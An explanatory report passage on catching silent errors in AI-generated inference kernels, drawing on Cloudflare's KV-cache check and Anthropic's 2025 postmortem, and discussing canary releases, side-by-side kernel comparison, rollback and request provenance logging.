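Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a defence that runs on live servers. Each page of the KV cache has a tag that changes whenever the server reassigns the page. Before a decode step reads the cache, the server compares the tags with those it recorded for the request. If they differ, it aborts the request, and the user gets an error instead of a wrong answer. In Cloudflare's tests, the check reduced throughput by less than 1%. It runs separately from the attention kernel, so it would probably not detect a kernel that is given the right pages and then calculates a wrong address.

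### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes silent errors in a large service in unusual detail. It doesn't attribute any of them to AI-written code, but it does show how they were detected. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. By late August the complaints were frequent enough that the company investigated, and it found three overlapping faults.

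| Fault | Start | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long prompts | 5 August | Worse answers for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
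| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The compiler fault is the most relevant to kernels. Claude's models computed token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processor natively uses fp32. To speed up the computation, the compiler (the program that turns source code into chip instructions) moved some operations to fp32. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable then used slightly different numbers.

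As a simplified example of how a sampler can drop a token this way, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.92. The nearest bf16 number is 0.921875. If one step records that rounded value as the highest probability, and a second step keeps only tokens whose fp32 probability is at least that high, the second step drops the top token because 0.92 is less than 0.921875.

Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

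The fault was very hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The company saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there after nine or ten days. It withdrew the change for Opus 3 eight days later, after user reports consistent with the same fault. Engineers never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change there too.

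Before the release, Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, manual spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated bad token, and the evaluations were too noisy. Symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody had a clear way to connect complaints with particular changes.

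The company switched to the exact method for finding the top tokens and to fp32 for some other operations, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Comparing the token-selection code with a reference at many batch sizes might have caught the compiler fault before release, since the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. But a test of that code in isolation could have passed, because the fault depended on the surrounding operations. This is a good reason to test the complete compiled program as well as each kernel.

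### No public case of a faulty generated kernel

As of early December 2026, no public incident appears to have been traced to a generated kernel. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a later decline in quality, which the company resolved in April 2026. Three changes to products such as its coding tool caused the decline, and the inference layer was unaffected. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code, but that report concerns software in general, not kernels.

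The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that generated kernels in production are correct. For a case to become public, somebody has to notice the errors, trace them to one kernel, know that a model wrote it, and publish the result. Companies rarely release as much detail as Anthropic did in 2025.

Outsiders can monitor a service, but not very precisely. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that tests Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 78 hard questions every day. A single answer changes the daily score by 1.3 percentage points, so only a large or lasting decline would stand out. A decline could also come from the model's settings or the coding tool, so the tracker couldn't show that a kernel was responsible.

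### Limited first release

An operator can first use a new kernel to serve a small share of users, which limits the damage if the kernel is faulty. Crashes or large amounts of nonsensical output will show up quickly, but a small loss of quality takes much longer to detect.

Suppose users normally flag 1% of answers as bad, and a faulty kernel ruins one more answer in every thousand. If users flag all of these, the rate rises to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 63,000 answers from the new kernel. A service that gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new kernel will need more than six days to collect that many. If users flag only one in ten of the ruined answers, the operator will need about six million answers, which would take more than a year and a half.

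The trial also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault. If the test group is on one type of chip or mostly sends short prompts, a fault on another chip or in long prompts may not appear. The operator should run the trial through the busiest hours and assign requests to the old and new kernels at random within each type of chip. Otherwise a difference in complaints may come from the users or the hardware rather than the kernel.

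### Running old and new kernels side by side

A more sensitive method is to run the old and new kernels on the same live input. The server answers the user with the old kernel's output. For a sample of requests, it also runs the new kernel on the same arrays and checks whether the outputs differ by more than rounding allows. A single clear disagreement is enough to start an investigation, so the operator doesn't have to wait for complaints. The inputs have the shapes and values that occur in production, which test authors often fail to anticipate. The server can record just the array sizes and the error, which avoids storing users' conversations.

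Sampling keeps the extra computation low but delays the discovery of rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day will have about 100 affected requests. Comparing 1% of requests would catch about one of these a day, and comparing 0.1% would catch about one every ten days.

Running a second kernel also changes the server's timing and memory use, so a data race or a fault like the one in Anthropic's compiler may disappear during the comparison. To reduce this problem, the operator can send copies of some requests to a separate server that uses only the new kernel. That server has to process the tokens the old server generated, as in a comparison of token probabilities before release. This requires a second set of machines, and batches on the two servers may still differ.

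Both methods miss errors that the old and new kernels share. Comparing answers with a different model's wouldn't solve this, because two models that are working correctly often disagree. Tech Trenches found no published case of anyone using disagreement between models as a live alarm with a known false-alarm rate.

### Keeping the old kernel ready

If a new kernel looks faulty, switching back to the old one is usually safer than repairing the new one under pressure. The operator can switch before anyone understands the cause, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4. But the old kernel has to keep working with the current compiler, drivers and models, so it needs regular tests even while it is not in use. A kernel for a new chip may have no predecessor, so the operator needs a slower library version to switch to instead.

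The operator also needs enough machines to go back to the old kernels. If the new kernels cut the computing needed per request by 20%, the old ones need 25% more than the new ones, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. A service that has filled the freed capacity with more users may have to switch back gradually or limit requests.

Switching kernels doesn't repair the KV cache, so the operator also has to delete any reusable entries that the faulty kernel wrote.

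### Recording which kernel served which request

Anthropic's difficulty in matching complaints to changes shows why a server should record what produced each answer. It is enough to store the server and compiler versions, the chip type, the batch sizes and the version of the table that selects kernels by shape, because engineers can work out from these which kernels ran. Logging every kernel run would be impractical, since one answer can involve tens of thousands of them.

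Suppose one kernel handles 10% of requests and the operator receives 40 complaints. About four should involve that kernel by chance. If 15 do, the operator should strongly suspect a fault in the kernel, because the probability of 15 or more by chance is below 1 in 100,000. But the complaints may have another cause. If the server uses that kernel only for long prompts, for example, users may complain more because long prompts are harder for the model. The operator should therefore compare requests of similar length before concluding that the kernel is faulty.

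Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a system fingerprint to every response. This is a code that changes whenever the service's software changes. Users could then see whether a decline in their own test results began with an update, and include the code when reporting a bad answer.

These records can also point to the wrong kernel. If a faulty kernel wrote a bad value into a shared cache entry, a later request may read it while running only sound kernels. Tracing such an error requires a record of which kernel version wrote each cache entry as well as which version produced the answer.
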